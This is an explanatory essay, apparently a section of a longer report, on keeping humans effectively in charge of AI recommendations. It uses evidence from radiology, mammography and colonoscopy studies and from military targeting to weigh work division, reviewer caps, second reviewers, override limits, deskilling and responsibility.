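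The existing trials of trained doctors do not measure the benefit of training, because neither the earlier trial of automation bias nor the nudge trial had an untrained group. The West Point cadets differed from the civilians in more than their training. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen half of a group about one system's errors, then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

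Training happens beforehand, so it does not itself add time to a decision. Under a deadline, the most useful lessons are probably those people can apply at a glance, such as "distrust any label based on images more than five years old". Staff would also need new lessons after software updates, because an update can remove some errors and introduce others.

### Dividing the work

Another approach gives the AI and the person different jobs, so that the person doesn't have to weigh the AI's opinion against her own in every case. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, proposed this in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models:

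- The AI goes first, for example by preparing a patient's history from the medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital allocates cases, giving some to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both.

A hospital could change how AI and radiologists divide the work to suit the situation. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays first overnight, but radiologists go first when they are teaching trainees. Their proposal is an argument rather than a trial result, so they call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

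Agarwal and colleagues, including Rajpurkar, ran the experiment with 227 radiologists described earlier. They concluded that hospitals should usually give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. This conclusion holds only while radiologists are bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own readings, so better training or displays could overturn it.

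Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. It is confident in 60 of the 100 and right in 98% of those, but it is right in only 78% of the other 40. A doctor who is right 80% of the time in both groups could decide the 40 uncertain cases and leave the rest to the AI. Together they would get 90.8 right, barely more than the AI alone. But if she has 100 minutes for the day's work, she can now spend two and a half minutes on each of her 40 cases instead of one minute on each of 100. If the extra time raises her accuracy on them to 90%, the total becomes 94.8.

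So under time pressure, much of the benefit of dividing the work can come from the time it frees. But in the 60 cases that the AI handles alone, it makes the decision instead of giving advice, so no person has the final say. The hospital still chooses the rule for allocating cases.

### Sorting scans in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial described earlier tested a milder version, in which a radiologist still read every mammogram. According to Lund University, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

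Sorting can save a lot of work. If the AI sends ten of every 100 examinations to two readers and the rest to one, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200. They can use the time saved to read more examinations or to look harder at the risky ones.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers missed at screening and found before the next round or within two years of the last one.

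| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was not much worse, and it did. The method's interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the true difference could plausibly range from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes beyond this evidence by presenting the 12% as a reduction caused by the AI. There is stronger evidence that the AI-supported method found a larger share of cancers at screening (p = 0.031).

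Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings, as interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been noticed in that period. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and only longer follow-up will show how many.

The AI both sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot separate their effects. But it shows that a programme can give fewer examinations a second reader without missing noticeably more cancers, at least with an AI as good as this one. A hospital could check that this remains true by still sending a random sample of low-risk examinations to a second reader.

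Sorting suits work under a deadline because the software can finish before anyone opens the case. But a wrong score can draw human attention away from a case that needs it. Military staff would need to sort targets by more than the software's confidence, or a case like the school in Minab could get only a quick review. Old evidence or nearby homes would be better reasons for a second look.

### Protecting the time to decide

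The remedies so far try to make better use of a person's time, but an organisation can also guarantee that she has enough of it. Staff can do much of the slow work before a crisis. Suppose a military database holds 10,000 potential targets and checking each one against recent images takes half an hour. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could check them all in about 31 working days. They would have to repeat the checks regularly, and the checks would not cover a vehicle that appeared an hour ago. But they could have caught the school in Minab, which had been visibly separate from the base for about ten years.

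A cap limits how many recommendations each reviewer receives. With the shifts, breaks and five-minute checks assumed earlier, each reviewer can handle 108. The software could stop sending her more at that point, and commanders would then have to find more reviewers or accept fewer strikes. A cap gives reviewers time to check each recommendation, but they could still rush through their 108 to go home early.

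For irreversible acts, such as a strike, the organisation could require two people to agree. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and each reviewer catches half of the errors that reach her. One reviewer would miss five errors, and two would miss two or three if they notice different things. If both read the same outdated entry, the second may catch none of the remaining five. The second reviewer should therefore check a different source, as Petrov did when he considered the ground radars as well as the satellites.

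Adding a second reviewer also takes more time and causes more correct advice to be rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects one correct recommendation in ten, and either can stop the action, together they reject 19% of correct recommendations. A second reviewer is therefore worthwhile only where a wrongful approval is much worse than a delay. MASAI suggests that organisations can reserve the second reviewer for such cases.

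If nobody checks a recommendation in time, the software can treat it as refused. If refusing is dangerous, as with an unread stroke alert, the software should pass the case to another person instead. The organisation should count the recommendations that expire, because a rising number means it has too few reviewers.

The evidence for these rules is mostly arithmetic and past failures. A proper test would randomly assign similar teams to work with or without a cap or a second reviewer, and mix some wrong recommendations in with the right ones. Researchers would count the errors each team approved and the right recommendations it delayed or rejected. They could run this test in military exercises without risk to anyone.

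Organisations can also watch for signs that a system has started to fail, which individuals do badly. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to monitor an AI than physicians who treat patients under time pressure. Suppose doctors normally disagree with an AI in 10% of cases, and the rate rises to 40% after a fault. A doctor with ten cases a day would see four disagreements instead of one, which she might attribute to chance. A hospital with 20 such doctors would see 80 instead of 20 and could investigate the same evening.

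### When overrides do harm on average

If people's overrides introduce more errors than they correct, an organisation could make overriding harder by asking for a reason, requiring a colleague's agreement or forbidding overrides for some kinds of case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out the argument that where an AI is consistently better than people, a human reviewer mostly adds noise.

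Some evidence supports forbidding overrides. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If people made 30 overrides, 20 replacing a right answer and 10 correcting a wrong one, forbidding all 30 would yield a net gain of ten right answers.

A milder limit might gain less or even do harm. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated workspace for psychologists, lets them accept the AI's advice with one click but asks for a short confirmation before they override it. The designers wanted to discourage impulsive changes without taking away the choice. If this step stopped half of the good overrides and half of the bad ones in the example, people would get five more answers right. If it stopped three-quarters of the good overrides and only a quarter of the bad ones, they would get 2.5 fewer right. A hospital would have to measure which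 overrides its extra step prevents, especially where staff are so rushed that even a ten-second confirmation could deter them from overriding.

### Rare failures

Average accuracy while a system works well is a poor guide to what happens when it breaks. In the heart-sound experiment, people did worse than the AI at first, scoring 81% when it was right 90% of the time. When the AI got everything wrong, they still got 58% right, but they would have scored 0% under a rule against overriding it.

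Based on these figures, letting people freely override the AI protects against its failures but lowers accuracy when it works. If a system always either worked at 90% accuracy or failed completely, and people responded as they did in the experiment, free overriding would improve average accuracy only if the system failed in more than about 13% of cases. A hospital that monitored its AI and switched it off when it failed would do better than one that relied on each doctor to notice.

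Monitoring works less well for rare errors. No overall accuracy figure would have revealed one school among thousands of military sites. A person checking the individual case may be the only safeguard against an error like that, so a limit on overriding should at least exempt people who have found new evidence.

### Do people lose their skills?

People who seldom judge for themselves may get worse at it, and a later failure of the AI would then do more damage. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns that clinicians who hand over a task such as detection may also stop judging whether the AI has done it well. The most widely discussed evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

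In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI in some colonoscopies to point out possible growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises how the doctors performed without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

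The drop was unlikely to be due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying.

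Another figure suggests that something else had changed. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Before they had any AI, they found them in 28.4%. Chance could explain this gap, but so could heavier workloads or different patients, which would have lowered both later figures.

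A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients from each half. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in that study had found more invasive cancers without the AI, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors with tiny growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without the AI and 16 with it, and that the patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured. They gave the rates as 1.8% and 0.7%, but 31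 of 2,356 is only 1.3%, so the size of the gap is unclear. They agreed that only larger and longer studies could settle whether the AI prevents cancer.

Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but researchers have not yet confirmed it. The doctors in both studies were free to ignore the AI, so neither study tested a limit on overriding. A limit might weaken skills more, since people would get even less practice in rejecting wrong advice. Working regularly without AI, or giving a first answer before seeing the advice, could help people maintain their skills, though either would take some time. Maintaining skills may be a better reason to ask for a first answer than improving the decision at hand, where the effect is uncertain.

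### Who answers for a decision?

An organisation that limits overrides makes part of the decision, so it should accept part of the responsibility. It is unfair to blame a doctor for following advice that her hospital forbade her to reject. Even without a ban, fear of blame may discourage overrides, as the experiments with mock jurors suggested.

Small changes in procedure can also affect who gets the blame. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) reports that how responsible mock jurors consider a radiologist can depend on whether she reviewed the images once or twice when using AI. Hospitals should therefore record the doctor's first answer, the AI's advice and any reason for overriding it, so that investigators can later see what the doctor knew and what the rules allowed her to do.

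The case for limiting overrides is strongest where an organisation has measured its own staff's overrides, found that they do harm, and can detect and switch off a failing system. Some routine readings of medical images may meet these conditions. Military strike decisions do not, because nobody has published comparable measurements and the enemy can alter the software's inputs. Any extra step should fall on the officer who approves a strike, because wrongly refusing a strike is usually easier to correct than wrongly approving one.
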